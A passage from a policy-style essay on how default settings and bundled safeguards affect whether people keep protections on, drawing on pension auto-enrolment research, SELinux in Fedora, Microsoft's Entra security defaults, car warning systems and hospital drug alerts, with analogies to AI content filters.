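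The evidence is less clear on whether a higher default rate drives people out of automatic plans. Choukhmane compared 159,216 workers hired before or after 86 American plans raised their defaults, and found that participation fell. But a graph in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows almost the same participation under a 3% default as under a 6% one. If higher defaults in this range do make people opt out entirely, the effect is probably small.

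Haggag and Paci (2014), in *Default Tips*, used data on over 13 million New York taxi rides and found that default suggestions had a large effect on tips. But when the suggested amounts were higher, more passengers left no tip on their card.

### What happens at 12%

In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied an even stricter default at a British firm. The firm enrolled new employees at 12% of pay but added its own money only to contributions above that, up to 18%. Twelve percent was therefore probably a poor choice for almost anyone. After a year, 25% of the 671 employees had never left the default, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. Thirty-one percent had gone down to 4%, the lowest rate the plan normally allowed. Few had settled just below 12%, so most of those who left the default moved well away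 from it.

The firm had no comparison group with a lower default, and the researchers excluded employees who left the plan, so their data cannot measure total opt-out. But the firm also set a default for how the money was invested, and 66% of employees still had it after a year. In the whole sample, 48% had changed their contribution but not their investments, while 27% had changed both. Most people who changed their contribution therefore kept the default investments. The researchers suggest that employees knew how much they wanted to save but felt less sure about investing, or that the investment default suited them well enough.

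Even employees who don't object strongly to a default may leave it eventually. Using data from over 100 American plans and a panel of British workers, Choukhmane (2025) found that the gains from automatic enrolment shrink between 12 and 36 months, as people whose employers didn't enrol them catch up. A model that fits these patterns needs a switching cost of only about $250, less than earlier studies had estimated. An over-strict filter could cost a business much more than that. In the keep-or-drop model of the medical chatbot, where one point stood for $1,000, $250 would be a quarter of a point.

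### Choosing a default from what people pick unprompted

*How to choose a default* (Beshears, Mason and Benartzi, 2022), by three of the researchers behind the 6%-to-11% experiment, presents a method for deciding where to set a default. In the paper's experiment, about 12,000 employees saw a blank box, a default of 7% or a default of 10%. The researchers expected both defaults to raise savings, but neither significantly changed participation or the average contribution. Compared with the blank box, the average contribution changed by −0.02 percentage points with the 7% default and +0.08 with the 10% default.

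The defaults still affected employees' choices. More employees ended up at exactly 7% or 10%, but some came down from higher rates and others came up from lower ones, so these changes roughly cancelled out. A moderate default filter setting could similarly persuade careless deployers to keep more protection while also attracting cautious ones who would have picked something stricter.

The model starts from the blank-box group, whose choices show what people pick unprompted. Call a person's unprompted choice *L* and the default *D*. The probability that the default influences this person is

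(1 − *A*) × (1 − |*D* − *L*| / *R*),

and zero if *L* is further than *R* from the default. *R* is therefore the reach of the default. *A* is zero for most choices, but for multiples of five it takes a value *F* between 0 and 1, because people are reluctant to give up round numbers. A person whom the default influences ends up at (1 − *W*)*L* + *WD*, rounded to the nearest whole percent, where *W* is the fraction of the distance that the person moves.

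The researchers tried all combinations of the three parameters, in small steps, and compared the predictions with what employees had done under defaults from 6% to 11%. The best fit had *R* = 1.5 and *F* = 0.3, with any *W* above 0.5. The table compares these results with the researchers' illustration of a strong default, which has *R* = 12 and the same *F*.

| Unprompted choice | Default | Chance of influence, fitted model | Chance of influence, strong default |
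|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 7% | 33% | 92% |
| 5% | 7% | 0% | 58% |
| 6% | 10% | 0% | 67% |
| 5% | 10% | 0% | 41% |

In the fitted model, a default affects only people who would have chosen something within one percentage point of it, though in the real data a few people further away moved as well. The best default for raising the average is therefore just above the most common unprompted choices, where it raises many people and lowers few. For these employees that was 6% or 7%, although the gain was tiny. A strong default raises the average most when it is set well above the common choices.

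To apply this to a filter, a provider could ask some new deployers to pick a level without showing them a default, then set the default slightly stricter than the most popular answers. However, the model was designed for long, ordered lists of options and isn't meant for menus of about five or fewer. It also fits poorly when people don't notice the default. And it assumes that anyone who responds to the default moves towards it, so it can't account for the employees who stayed out of the plan when they saw 11%. A provider worried about deployers switching the filter off entirely would have to measure that separately.

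*Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, 2020) also considers how people's choices affect others. If the designer and the choosers want the same thing, a good rule of thumb is to pick the default that the fewest people will leave, which under some simplifying assumptions is the most commonly preferred setting. If higher settings also benefit other people, the best default is higher, but only up to a point. When that benefit is large, the best default is the setting above the most common preference where the number of people preferring each setting falls most steeply. There, the people the default moves up from just below it outnumber those it moves down from just above it by the widest margin.

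If deployers' preferred strictness followed a normal distribution, that point would be one standard deviation above the average. So even a provider that cared greatly about strangers would have reason to avoid the strictest possible default. The result assumes that opting out takes little effort and that deployers who opt out get exactly the setting they want. An all-or-nothing package doesn't let them choose that setting, which makes an over-strict default even riskier.

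### When somebody works against the default

Retirement defaults face little opposition. Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, points out that employers, pension providers and most employees generally all benefit when more people take part. Policymakers who admired these results then used defaults in areas where one side stood to lose from them, including bank overdrafts, which Willis examined.

An American rule bars banks from charging overdraft fees unless the customer has chosen overdraft coverage, so customers who do nothing don't pay the fees. But banks want the fees, and they largely control how customers hear about the choice and make it. Willis argues that this let them undermine every mechanism that normally keeps people in a default. If people stay because leaving takes effort, for instance, a bank can make leaving easy.

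Willis calls such defaults slippery, and expects them wherever a motivated firm opposes the default and has access to the customer, the decision is confusing, and customers are unsure what they want. The people who leave may also be those the default would have helped most, since a bank earns most from customers who would run up many fees. Willis considers remedies such as making people spend time under the default before they can leave, or putting an intermediary between firm and customer. But Willis concludes that where firms have the motive and means to move people out, a protective default is unlikely to work without rules that directly limit what the firms may do. The closest equivalent for AI filters is a locked safeguard.

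A point similar to Willis's about who leaves a default could apply to filters. A filter on sexual content will block the most messages in products whose users often ask for such content. The deployers with the strongest business reason to switch it off may therefore be the ones with the most traffic it is meant to stop.

### Are deployers passive savers or motivated firms?

A deployer can have the same motive as a bank to move away from a default. A bank has to talk its customers out of the default, but a deployer can loosen an adjustable filter without asking its users, so it doesn't need them to be confused or unsure of what they want. If the filter is losing the deployer customers, the default is likely to be slippery.

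However, deployers have this motive only once a filter causes trouble. The maker of a recipe app may never see a false alarm, and so has as little reason to open the settings page as an employee who is content with 3%. A deployer may also care about changing only one filter, just as the employees of the British firm changed their contributions and left their investments alone. Many deployers would probably do the same if each filter had its own switch, but they can't if the filters share one.

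When a filter is off by default, as Gemini's adjustable filters are, deployers who never change the settings go without it. Providers can also have a reason to want filters switched off. If a law required filters to be on by default, a provider that feared losing deployers to a competitor could put a large "turn off" button on the first page of its setup guide.

Defaults probably have even less influence when people take time to decide. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments and a meta-analysis in which defaults had a greater advantage when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. A company that reviews its settings before a launch would then be less likely to keep the default than an engineer in a hurry. If the company's lawyers take part, the review might just as well lead to a stricter setting.

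When Germany's public pension system introduced automatic enrolment for low-income employees, participation rose by 23 percentage points even though most people opted out, according to *Opt-in or Opt-out?* by Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter. The effect was stronger among people who didn't know whether they were enrolled, and weaker where the options were simple and opting out was easy. A default could similarly raise the number of deployers who keep a filter, even if most switch it off. But developers may find a filter setting easier to change than a pension, since it can be a single line of code.

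None of these experiments tested a choice made by an organisation. The closest is the thermostat study, in which offices with several occupants showed no sign of behaving differently from offices with one, according to the OECD working paper on the experiment. But people who share an office have little in common with a company in which an engineer changes the setting, a manager answers for it and customers complain. The complaints may matter most, because a saver can accept a 10% default and forget about it, while a deployer with an over-strict filter is reminded of it every time a customer is blocked. Two months of savings data are therefore little evidence of how long a deployer would keep a default that draws repeated complaints.

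Changing a setting takes an engineer about the same time whether a product has a hundred users or a million, but the burden of false alarms grows with the number of users. Other things being equal, the largest deployers should therefore be the first to abandon an over-strict default, although they also have more to lose from a scandal. A saver who leaves a pension plan gives up only their own pension, but a deployer who switches off a filter removes it for every user of the product. If 90% of deployers kept the default but the 10% who switched it off handled most of the traffic, most conversations would run without the filter.

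## What happened when operating systems and company accounts shipped security as one package?

Employees who turned down a 12% pension contribution could still keep the plan's default investments, but people who tried a new Linux security system in spring 2004 found it harder to reject one part and keep the rest. When one of its rules broke a program they needed, the quickest fix was to switch off the whole system, and many apparently did. The developers then narrowed the rules, added switches for individual services and turned the system on for everyone. Fifteen years later, Microsoft began giving companies a package of sign-in protections that could only be switched on or off together.

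### What SELinux restricts

On an ordinary Linux computer, a program can do anything the person who started it can do, so an attacker who takes over someone's music player can read that person's mail. The Fedora Project explains in its documentation that if the program runs with the administrator's rights, the attacker can control every file on the machine.

SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux) adds another check. It assigns each running program to a domain and each file to a type, and a policy lists what programs in each domain may do with files of each type. Linux blocks anything that isn't on the list, even if the user has permission to do it. For instance, a suitable policy lets a web server read the pages it publishes but stops it from opening users' private files or sending spam, even if an attacker takes it over.

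SELinux raises a false alarm whenever its policy doesn't allow something harmless that a program needs to do. The program then fails, sometimes with no hint that SELinux was responsible.

### A strict policy for every program

The US National Security Agency (NSA) released SELinux in 2000. *Have You Driven an SELinux Lately?* (Morris, 2008), written by a developer at the software company Red Hat, describes how it reached ordinary users. In May 2004, Fedora Core 2, a free version of Linux that Red Hat sponsored, became the first operating system to support SELinux officially. The policy came largely from the NSA's own example and had rules for every program. Nobody had yet tuned it to the many ways people use Linux, and applications failed unexpectedly. Some blocks were correct because the applications had real programming errors, but users were still left with programs that didn't work.

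The Fedora team first tried SELinux in the second test version of Fedora Core 2. In *please try SELinux again*, a message to a Fedora mailing list, Walters (2004) reported that "a high percentage of Fedora developers" had disabled it during that test. This was an impression from talking with people at Red Hat's office, not a count. Developers know better than most people how to turn things off, but they also had an unusually good reason to leave SELinux on, since test versions are meant to find faults.

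In *Fedora Core 2 and SELinux*, Nottingham (2004) announced on 20 April that the release would include SELinux but leave it off by default. Internal and external testing had convinced the team that turning it on could damage both SELinux and Fedora. Anyone who wanted it had to type an extra word when starting the installer.

Ten days later, Smalley, who worked on SELinux at the NSA, argued in *Core 2 SELinux installation* (Smalley, 2004) that the trouble came from giving everyone the same policy. Every concession to ordinary users also weakened the policy for cautious ones. Fedora's default settings for the Mozilla web browser, for example, had already undone much of the benefit of the browser's rules. Smalley proposed a separate, relaxed policy, which would be simpler and easier to get right, "thus avoiding users disabling SELinux entirely". People who wanted the strict policy could still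 choose it.

Fedora bundled different users together under one setting, which is different from putting several safeguards behind one switch. The same setting had to suit both a bank's server and a student's laptop. An AI provider has the same problem when it gives a gynaecology chatbot and a children's game the same filter threshold.

A relaxed policy would also leave gaps. Bill Rugolsky, whose message Smalley was answering, compared confining the mail server but not the browser to double-locking the front door and leaving the bathroom window open. He thought browsers and mail programs needed SELinux most, because some users will always open the wrong link or attachment.

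### Nine services instead of everything

Fedora Core 3, released in November 2004, turned SELinux on by default with a new "targeted" policy, which was more relaxed than the strict policy. Linux Journal's *What's New in Fedora Core 3 SE Linux* lists nine background services that the targeted policy confined, including the Apache web server and the programs that look up internet addresses and keep the clock right. Several of these services communicate with other computers over a network. Most other programs, including everything a person started after logging in, ran as they would have without SELinux. Users willing to do the extra work could still choose the strict policy.

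Users could also switch off enforcement for Apache alone with one command, leaving it on for the other eight services. Another option was permissive mode, in which SELinux logs what it would have blocked but allows it, so that an administrator can see which rules need changing.

The improved policy did not reach people who had disabled SELinux in Fedora Core 2, because it stayed disabled when they upgraded. Walters wrote the September message to ask them to re-enable it by hand. The keep-or-drop model predicts this kind of lasting opt-out.

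The narrower policy still caused trouble. In October 2004, a month before the release, developers argued about it in a thread titled *SELinux should be off by default in FC3*. One of them had written that the default policy was meant to be invisible "unless you're an exploit" but seemingly wasn't. Grennan (2004) agreed, citing customers who could only upload files to a web server and so couldn't repair the files' SELinux labels. Another participant, who sold web hosting, already found it hard to explain ordinary file permissions to customers.

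Orton (2004), a Red Hat developer, objected that people would now have to understand SELinux to do normal things with Apache, such as running the small programs that generate web pages. Even the command that checks Apache's settings printed nothing, when it should have printed "OK". Walters conceded that people would have to understand SELinux but replied that turning off enforcement for Apache alone was extremely easy.

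The next day, Orton called the policy an "invisible tripwire" for new administrators. Another developer said that people could always turn off all of SELinux with one line and a restart. Walters answered that it would be far better to disable protection just for Apache.

Turning off SELinux entirely and using the switch for Apache each took about one command, so typing effort could hardly explain which one an administrator chose. But to use the switch, an administrator first had to work out that SELinux had caused the failure and then learn that the switch existed. Someone who only suspected SELinux could turn it all off and see whether the problem went away. A separate switch is much less useful if the error message doesn't point to it. Developers who get an empty reply from an AI model face the same difficulty.

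Orton also predicted that users would replace Fedora's version of Apache with one they built from the original source code. Walters called this bad advice but accepted that it might work for a while, since the new copy might not have the label that triggered SELinux's rules. On such a machine, SELinux would be on but would not protect the web server, and a count of machines with SELinux enabled would miss this.

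Walters had also offered to weaken the Apache rules so that most web pages would need no special labels. That would have reduced the false alarms without anyone changing a setting, but given less protection.

### How many people kept it on?

Nobody seems to have counted how many people switched SELinux off in Fedora Core 2 or 3. The earliest figures come from Smolt, a program that Fedora users could run to send in a description of their computer. In February 2008, *SELinux smolt stats* (Morris, 2008) reported that SELinux was listed as on for 46.7% of 347,347 machines. However, Smolt had collected this information only since Fedora 8, and a later message in the thread explained that the rest could include machines that had not reported whether SELinux was on or off. For Fedora 8 machines alone, the figure was 94%.

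Even that number is unreliable. Morris counted 136,719 machines running versions that should have reported their SELinux status, yet the database listed 162,262 with SELinux on. Morris also confirmed that "on" included permissive mode, so SELinux may not have been protecting some of these machines. And people who volunteer a description of their computer may not be typical Fedora users.

In June 2010, Wade (2010), also of Red Hat, cited Smolt as showing that 33% of users turned SELinux off. A few weeks later, Sundaram (2010) gave a similar figure in *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*, reporting that 68.9% had it on. Sundaram was replying to a developer who wrote that nobody they knew enabled it. The apparent fall from 94% to 69% may not be real, because the earlier figure covers only one version of Fedora and the later ones may include older machines.

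There seems to be no reliable count after 2010. Hoffman (2012), in *selinux on/off percentage*, a thread among users of the related system CentOS, quotes someone who knew of no general statistics and had SELinux turned off on a home server. Some people evidently still turn off enforcement for the whole machine. The chair of the AlmaLinux OS Foundation, which oversees another relative of Red Hat's system, listed a talk against the habit at a conference in June 2026, *'setenforce 0' Is Not the Solution* (benny, 2026), named after the command that puts all of SELinux into permissive mode. According to the talk's description, three other commands fix 90% of wrongly blocked actions.

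### What else changed in Fedora

It would be convenient if Fedora had changed only the switches between the two releases. In fact, it changed at least four things.

| | Fedora Core 2 tests | Fedora Core 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs under strict rules | All | Nine services |
| Default in the final release | Off | On |
| Loosening the rules for one service | Change the policy and rebuild it | One command |
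| State of the policy | Hundreds of faults coming to light | Months of repairs |

The shorter list of confined programs probably mattered most. Someone who never ran a web server was unlikely to see a false alarm from the rules for Apache, and didn't need a switch to exempt it. Fedora also kept the master switch, so users could turn off the whole package as easily as before. If more of them kept it on, fewer false alarms would be enough to explain why.

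SELinux later grew again, apparently without driving most users away. By April 2008, its developers had written rules for several hundred applications, and Morris still reported that a significant majority of Fedora 8 users seemed to have it on. Fedora had meanwhile added a tool that told users when SELinux had blocked something and suggested a fix. *OLS* (Edge, 2008), a report of a talk by Morris, notes the risk that users would apply these fixes blindly. But the tool also made it easier to find the right switch, help that the developers in the October argument had lacked. The size of a package may therefore matter less than how often it blocks harmless work and how easily people can find the cause.

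Fedora Core 2 is also an imperfect example of one strict control leading people to turn off a whole package, because its policy had faults throughout. Given separate switches, developers might have turned off dozens of its parts. The case shows that people will abandon a package that causes constant trouble, even one they helped build, but we can't tell from it what they would have done if only one rule had been bad.

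### One switch for a company's sign-ins

Microsoft's package comes closer to that situation. Many companies manage their employees' accounts through Microsoft's Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory, where each company has its own area, called a tenant. In October 2019, Microsoft introduced "security defaults", a fixed set of protections that it turns on for new tenants.

Microsoft lists five controls in its documentation:

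- Everyone must register for multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, usually through a phone app.
- Administrators must give that second proof at every sign-in.
- Other users must give it when Microsoft considers it necessary, for instance because of their location or device.
- Older sign-in methods that can't ask for a second proof no longer work.
- Anyone who manages the company's cloud services must also give a second proof.

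The customer can turn the set on or off but can't change anything in it. A small firm with one old mail program that uses an outdated sign-in method would have to either replace the program or turn off all five controls, including the extra check on its administrators, which had caused no trouble. The deployer of a medical chatbot would face almost the same choice if the chatbot's sexual-content filter shared a switch with all its other filters.

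However, one reason to keep these controls together is that multifactor authentication protects much less if older sign-in methods still work. An attacker with a stolen password can use one of those methods to avoid the second proof. With five separate switches, the firm might turn off only the block on old methods and believe that the other four still protected every account. An exception for only the account that runs the old mail program would leave much less exposed. This argument applies less to content filters, since a hate-speech filter works just as well when the sexual-content filter is off.

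Microsoft offers finer control through another product, Conditional Access, which lets a company write its own rules, for example to exempt an emergency account or an automated process. But it requires a paid licence, and the company has to turn off security defaults before using it. Weinert (2020), who ran Microsoft's identity security team, told readers of *Introducing security defaults* who had exceptional cases in mind that security defaults weren't for them.

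### Replacing protection or abandoning it

A company that turns off security defaults may be tightening its security. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit organisation, publishes checklists of recommended settings. One of them tells companies to turn security defaults off, on the grounds that they prevent companies from using the more advanced settings elsewhere in the checklist. The security firm Tenable reproduces this item in *5.1.1.1 (L1) Ensure Security Defaults is disabled*, a check that a company would fail if it left the package on. Tenable has since marked the check as outdated.

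The item comes with a warning not to turn the package off until replacement rules are ready, including multifactor authentication for all users and a block on the old sign-in methods. Tenable adds that most organisations turning it off probably plan equivalent controls. Some may never finish them, for example because an administrator turns off the package, starts writing rules and is called away to more urgent work. A count of tenants with the package off would not distinguish this company from one that had replaced all five controls or one that had lost patience with the package. To separate them, Microsoft would have to check which protections each tenant had some weeks after turning the package off.

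Counts of AI deployers would have the same problem. A company that switches off a provider's filters might have bought better ones, built its own or decided to go without filters.

### How many companies keep Microsoft's package?

All the available figures come from Microsoft, which has an interest in showing that its package works. In January 2020, Weinert wrote that Microsoft had turned on security defaults for over 60,000 new tenants and that more than 5,000 others had turned them on themselves. Only a few hundred (around 1%) had opted out, mostly to use Conditional Access, but the package was then less than three months old.

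Microsoft reported that by November 2023, more than 80% of new tenants were leaving the package on, so fewer than a fifth had turned it off. Some of the difference from 2020 may come from companies that outgrew the package or had trouble with it over time. The mix of companies may also have changed.

More than 94% of existing tenants kept the package after Microsoft turned it on for them. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, explained that the rollout would begin with tenants that didn't use Conditional Access, had never used security defaults and weren't actively using old sign-in methods. Microsoft therefore started by leaving out the companies most likely to find one control too strict. The 94% is good evidence that companies keep a package when it doesn't get in their way, but little evidence of what they do when it does. Administrators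 could also refuse the package before it took effect, and Microsoft doesn't state whether the other 6% includes those who did.

The fixed set greatly increased the use of multifactor authentication. In 2017, 0.7% of monthly users used it. Microsoft made it free for every customer in 2018, and a year later the share had reached only 1.8%. After security defaults arrived, it rose to over 25%, helped by the move to remote work during the pandemic, and then to just over 37% in 2023. Security defaults accounted for more than half of that use. Making it free had done little, which suggests that most companies had never got round to turning it on. As in the pension studies, the default mattered most to people who weren't paying attention. Weinert's 2020 post gives a figure of about 9% for users who ever met a multifactor check, so the starting point depends on the measure.

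### Did the package prevent break-ins?

Microsoft also reports that tenants with security defaults have 80% fewer account break-ins, but it has described the comparison in different ways. In 2022, Weinert compared these tenants with all tenants. In 2023, Microsoft compared them with tenants that didn't have security defaults. In another post, Microsoft wrote that turning the package on "cut the number of compromises" by 80%, which would mean the package caused the whole difference.

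The package probably did prevent some break-ins. A second proof of identity stops an attacker who has only a password, and Microsoft reports in its documentation that its controls stop over 99.9% of common identity attacks. But many existing tenants qualified for the package because they weren't using old sign-in methods, and most of the sign-in attempts that compromised accounts came through those methods, so these tenants might have had fewer break-ins anyway. A randomised rollout, in which some eligible tenants got the package six months later than others, could have measured the effect properly.

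### Would separate switches have done better?

Whether one switch protected companies better than several depends on how many abandoned protection altogether. If, in the worst case, a fifth of new tenants turned off the package of five controls and put nothing in its place, 100 controls were lost for every 100 new tenants. With separate switches, tenants would have had to turn off an average of one control each to lose as many. Under this worst-case assumption, the single switch would have done serious harm.

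But suppose nine tenths of those companies moved to equally strong rules in Conditional Access. Then only 2 tenants in 100 lost their protection, which at five controls each is a loss of 10 controls. The single switch kept more controls in place if more than 10 tenants in 100 would have used a separate switch to turn off the block on old sign-in methods. Microsoft's published figures fit either result, because the 2023 retention figure doesn't show what the other tenants did next. The calculation also treats the five controls as equally valuable, although turning off the block on old methods weakens the rest.

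Comparing security-defaults customers with Conditional Access customers would not isolate the effect of separate switches. Conditional Access customers pay for a licence, tend to have more complicated needs and often employ people who understand security. If they kept more protection on, the reason might be their staff rather than the switches. Cars with a separate switch for each warning system allow a simpler comparison.

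The Microsoft case resembles AI deployment more than the experiments on savers do, because an administrator chooses for a whole organisation. But a company that drops multifactor authentication puts its own accounts at risk, so it has more reason to replace the package than a chatbot firm has to replace filters that mostly protect outsiders.

Microsoft has since moved towards separate controls. In November 2023, it announced three ready-made Conditional Access policies that customers could adjust, copy or turn off individually. Each policy first ran for 90 days in a mode that recorded what it would have blocked, much like SELinux's permissive mode. *Auto rollout of Conditional Access policies in Microsoft Entra ID* (Gupta, 2024) reports that over 500,000 tenants had the policies in that mode by February 2024.

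In 2025, Microsoft described a larger package, Baseline Security Mode, which its IT department had tested on the company's staff. Some teams still needed old file formats and sign-in methods, so the department asked the developers to let administrators exclude particular users. Microsoft (2025) wrote that the department knew from experience that customers "might hesitate to adopt the feature" without such exceptions. This is the judgement of people who run these systems, and it agrees with what Smalley wrote about Fedora in 2004. Neither Fedora nor Microsoft seems to have tested this judgement by giving similar customers packages that differed only in whether they allowed exceptions.

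## When each safeguard has its own switch, which ones do people turn off?

Microsoft's customers had to keep or drop five controls together, but many cars let drivers switch off one warning system and keep the rest. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, has checked several times which systems drivers leave on. Its researchers looked at the settings of cars brought to dealerships for servicing rather than asking the drivers.

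Forward collision warning alerts a driver who is about to hit the vehicle ahead, and many cars can also brake by themselves. Lane departure warning alerts a driver whose car leaves its lane without a turn signal, and lane departure prevention also nudges the car back.

### Lane warnings off, collision warnings on

IIHS's *Crashes avoided* (2016) describes a check of 184 Hondas equipped with both lane departure warning and forward collision warning. About a third had the lane warning on, while all but one had the collision warning on. So roughly 120 owners had the lane warning off, and at most one of them had the collision warning off too.

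Crash recorders show a similar pattern for cars on the road. In *EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles*, Wiacek, Firey and Mynatt examined 150 Hondas that had crashed between 2017 and 2021. The collision system was on in 149 of them and the lane system in 73. Crashed cars don't represent all cars, but if the collision system prevents crashes, cars with it switched off should be overrepresented in this sample, and only one car had it off.

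Drivers probably turn off lane warnings because they hear them so often, while a collision warning may stay silent for weeks. Many people don't signal when they change lanes, so the system warns them about something they meant to do. Shifted lane markings at roadworks also set it off. The lead researcher, Ian Reagan, told IIHS that people may not accept the feature if they see it as a "turn-signal nanny".

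The pattern extends beyond Honda. In *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2018) observed 983 vehicles from nine manufacturers in 2016. Lane systems were on in 51% of them. Among the vehicles that also had other systems, front crash prevention was on in 93%, blind spot monitoring in 99%, warnings of traffic crossing behind the car in 97%, and alerts for inattentive drivers in 90%. Owners who had the lane system off were more likely to call its warnings distracting and unnecessary. Most optional settings were still at their factory defaults, so some of these high rates may reflect inattention as much as approval.

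If the two Honda warnings had shared a switch, some owners would have put up with the lane warning to keep the other. If the warnings were equally useful, the shared switch would have done as much good as harm if half of the owners who would turn off only the lane warning had turned off both. But studies estimate that collision warning with automatic braking prevents up to half of front-to-rear crashes, while lane departure warning prevents only 3% to 11% of the crashes it targets. The shared switch would therefore probably have done more harm than good even if fewer than half of those owners had turned off both.

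### How much of the difference comes from the button?

Drivers' choices may reflect how easy each warning was to turn off as well as how annoying it was. In the Hondas, a driver could turn off the lane warning with a button near the instrument panel, but turning off the collision warning in the Accord and the Odyssey took several steps in a settings menu. A driver equally annoyed by both might have turned off only the lane warning.

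One Honda model, the CR-V, also had a button for its collision system. IIHS observed only six CR-Vs, and all six had the system on. Six cars are too few to show whether the button led, say, one owner in ten to turn the system off. But if drivers had turned off the collision system as often as the lane warning, the chance of all six being on would have been about 1 in 700. The button is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

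Across the nine makers, too, most lane systems had a button to turn them off, and front crash prevention usually didn't. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) points to one exception, the Volvo XC90, whose lane system took several menu steps to turn off and was on in 86% of those cars. However, that system also steers the car, and drivers generally kept steering systems on more often than systems that only warn.

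*Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) made a larger comparison, covering 2,384 vehicles from six makers at ten dealerships around Washington in 2023. Lane systems were on in 93% of cars with a menu setting and 81% of cars with a button. After allowing for the maker, the car's age and several other differences, a system with a menu setting was still 15% more likely to be on. A few extra taps had a real effect, but one far smaller than the gap of more than 60 percentage points between the two Honda warnings.

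### Lane warnings after the redesign

In the 2023 observations, lane systems were on in 87% of vehicles, up from 51% seven years earlier. By then, almost every car had lane departure prevention as well as a warning, more carmakers used a vibrating steering wheel instead of a sound, and more had moved the switch into a menu.

The sample had also changed. The researchers deliberately spent longer at Mazda and Volvo dealerships, and those two makes supplied 60% of the cars.

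| Maker | Main lane alert, besides a visual one | How to switch it off | Cars observed | Lane system on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda | Vibration or sound, as the driver chooses | Button or menu, depending on model | 718 | 99% |
| Volvo | Vibration | Button or menu, depending on model | 724 | 93% |
| Ford | Vibration | Button | 325 | 78% |
| Honda | Vibration, then sound | Button or menu, depending on model | 374 | 75% |
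| Hyundai | Sound | Button | 202 | 63% |
| Kia | Sound | Button | 41 | 56% |

Without Mazda and Volvo, the figure falls to about 73%, still well above 51%. Use of lane departure prevention also rose at Ford, Honda and Volvo, the three makers in both studies that had room to improve. So the redesign probably helped, though by less than the difference between the headline figures.

It is harder to say which change helped most. Hyundai and Kia, which both used sounds and buttons, had the lowest rates of systems left on, at 62% combined. Ford used buttons with vibration instead of sounds, and its rate was 78%. This fits the idea that beeping bothers people, although Fords differ from Hyundais and Kias in many other ways.

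Drivers also used intermediate settings. In 42% of the Fords, the warning was on and the steering was off, while 22% had the whole system off. Some owners with only the warning on might have turned everything off if the only alternative had been full steering assistance. Others may have kept the setting the car came with.

Accounts differ on the share of cars with front crash prevention switched on. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) gives 96%, while Autobody News' *More Drivers Embracing ADAS Features Like Lane Departure Prevention, Speed Alerts* gives 94%. In the full paper by Cox and colleagues, 96% of cars had at least the warning on and 93% had automatic braking on, so the 94% looks like a mistake. All these percentages cover only 293 cars, because most of the others had no off switch for the system or turned it back on at every start.

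Every vehicle with front crash prevention completely off was a Ford F-150 pickup. Ford lets owners disable the system in case they mount equipment such as a snowplough on the front bumper, and 14% of the 96 F-150s had it off. The researchers didn't record how many had a plough. When a maker adds an off switch for one legitimate use, anyone can use it for other reasons, which is a reason for AI providers to prefer exceptions limited to that use.

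### Speed warnings and what "off" means

Speed warnings show how defaults can make such figures hard to interpret. According to IIHS, visual warnings were on in 71% of the cars that had them, but only 14% of the cars that could also sound a warning had the sound on. Some drivers without the sound may never have changed the factory setting. A 2017 Mazda manual lists the warning as off by default, with only the speed limit displayed. If other Mazdas came the same way, owners who never opened the menu would have had no warning. Only 2% of Mazdas had the sound on, compared with 15% of Volvos, which made up three quarters of the cars with a sound option. Cox and colleagues didn't know every maker's factory settings, so they couldn't tell whether drivers disliked the sound or had never looked at the setting.

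Owners who turned on the sound were more likely to choose a looser threshold. About 70% of drivers with only a visual warning had it start at the speed limit, compared with 53% of those with the sound. In an earlier IIHS survey, 80% of drivers said they would accept a sound at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% at 1 or 2 mph over. People may tolerate a more intrusive safeguard if it goes off less often.

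Cars with the lane system on were also nearly twice as likely to have the speed warning on. This might be because drivers annoyed by one system switch off the other too, or because some drivers never change their settings in cars where both systems are on by default. The Hondas are better evidence on whether annoyance with one system leads drivers to switch off another, since many owners had the lane warning off but almost none of them also had the collision warning off.

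### Ranking drug alerts by severity

Hospitals have a similar problem with drug alerts. When a doctor orders a drug that could react badly with another the patient is taking, the ordering software warns the doctor, who can change the order or override the alert. Doctors override most of these alerts, so hospitals have tried making the serious ones stand out.

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American teaching hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Only one ranked its alerts by severity. Over a year, the hospitals generated 71,350 alerts. Doctors accepted 29% of alerts at the hospital that ranked them and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, they accepted 100% and 34%, respectively.

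The 100% is weaker evidence for ranking than it appears because of how the alerts worked. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes the ranked version used in the same hospital group's outpatient clinics and the unranked version used at one of its hospitals.

| Severity | With ranking | Without ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gravest | The doctor has to stop one of the two drugs | The doctor can override by typing a reason |
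| Middle | The doctor can override by giving a reason | The doctor can override by typing a reason |
| Mildest | A note on the screen that needs no response | The doctor can override by typing a reason |

Where alerts were ranked, doctors could not override the gravest ones. They accepted 100% of these alerts because the software allowed nothing else, as Paterno states for the clinics. A slide about the two hospitals, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, likewise labels the figures "100% (hard stop)" and "34% (not a hard stop)". The comparison shows what happens when a hospital locks a safeguard, not that doctors pay more attention to an alert marked as grave.

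The group used the lock sparingly. In the outpatient clinics, only 73 of 16,603 alerts were of the most serious kind. Many of these involved combining sildenafil, the drug in Viagra, with nitrates for heart disease, which doctors agree is dangerous. A lock causes little trouble if hardly anyone has a good reason to do what it prevents. Google's locked filter caused trouble for the Turkish lawyers because a fraud defence was a good reason to ask about a client's relationships.

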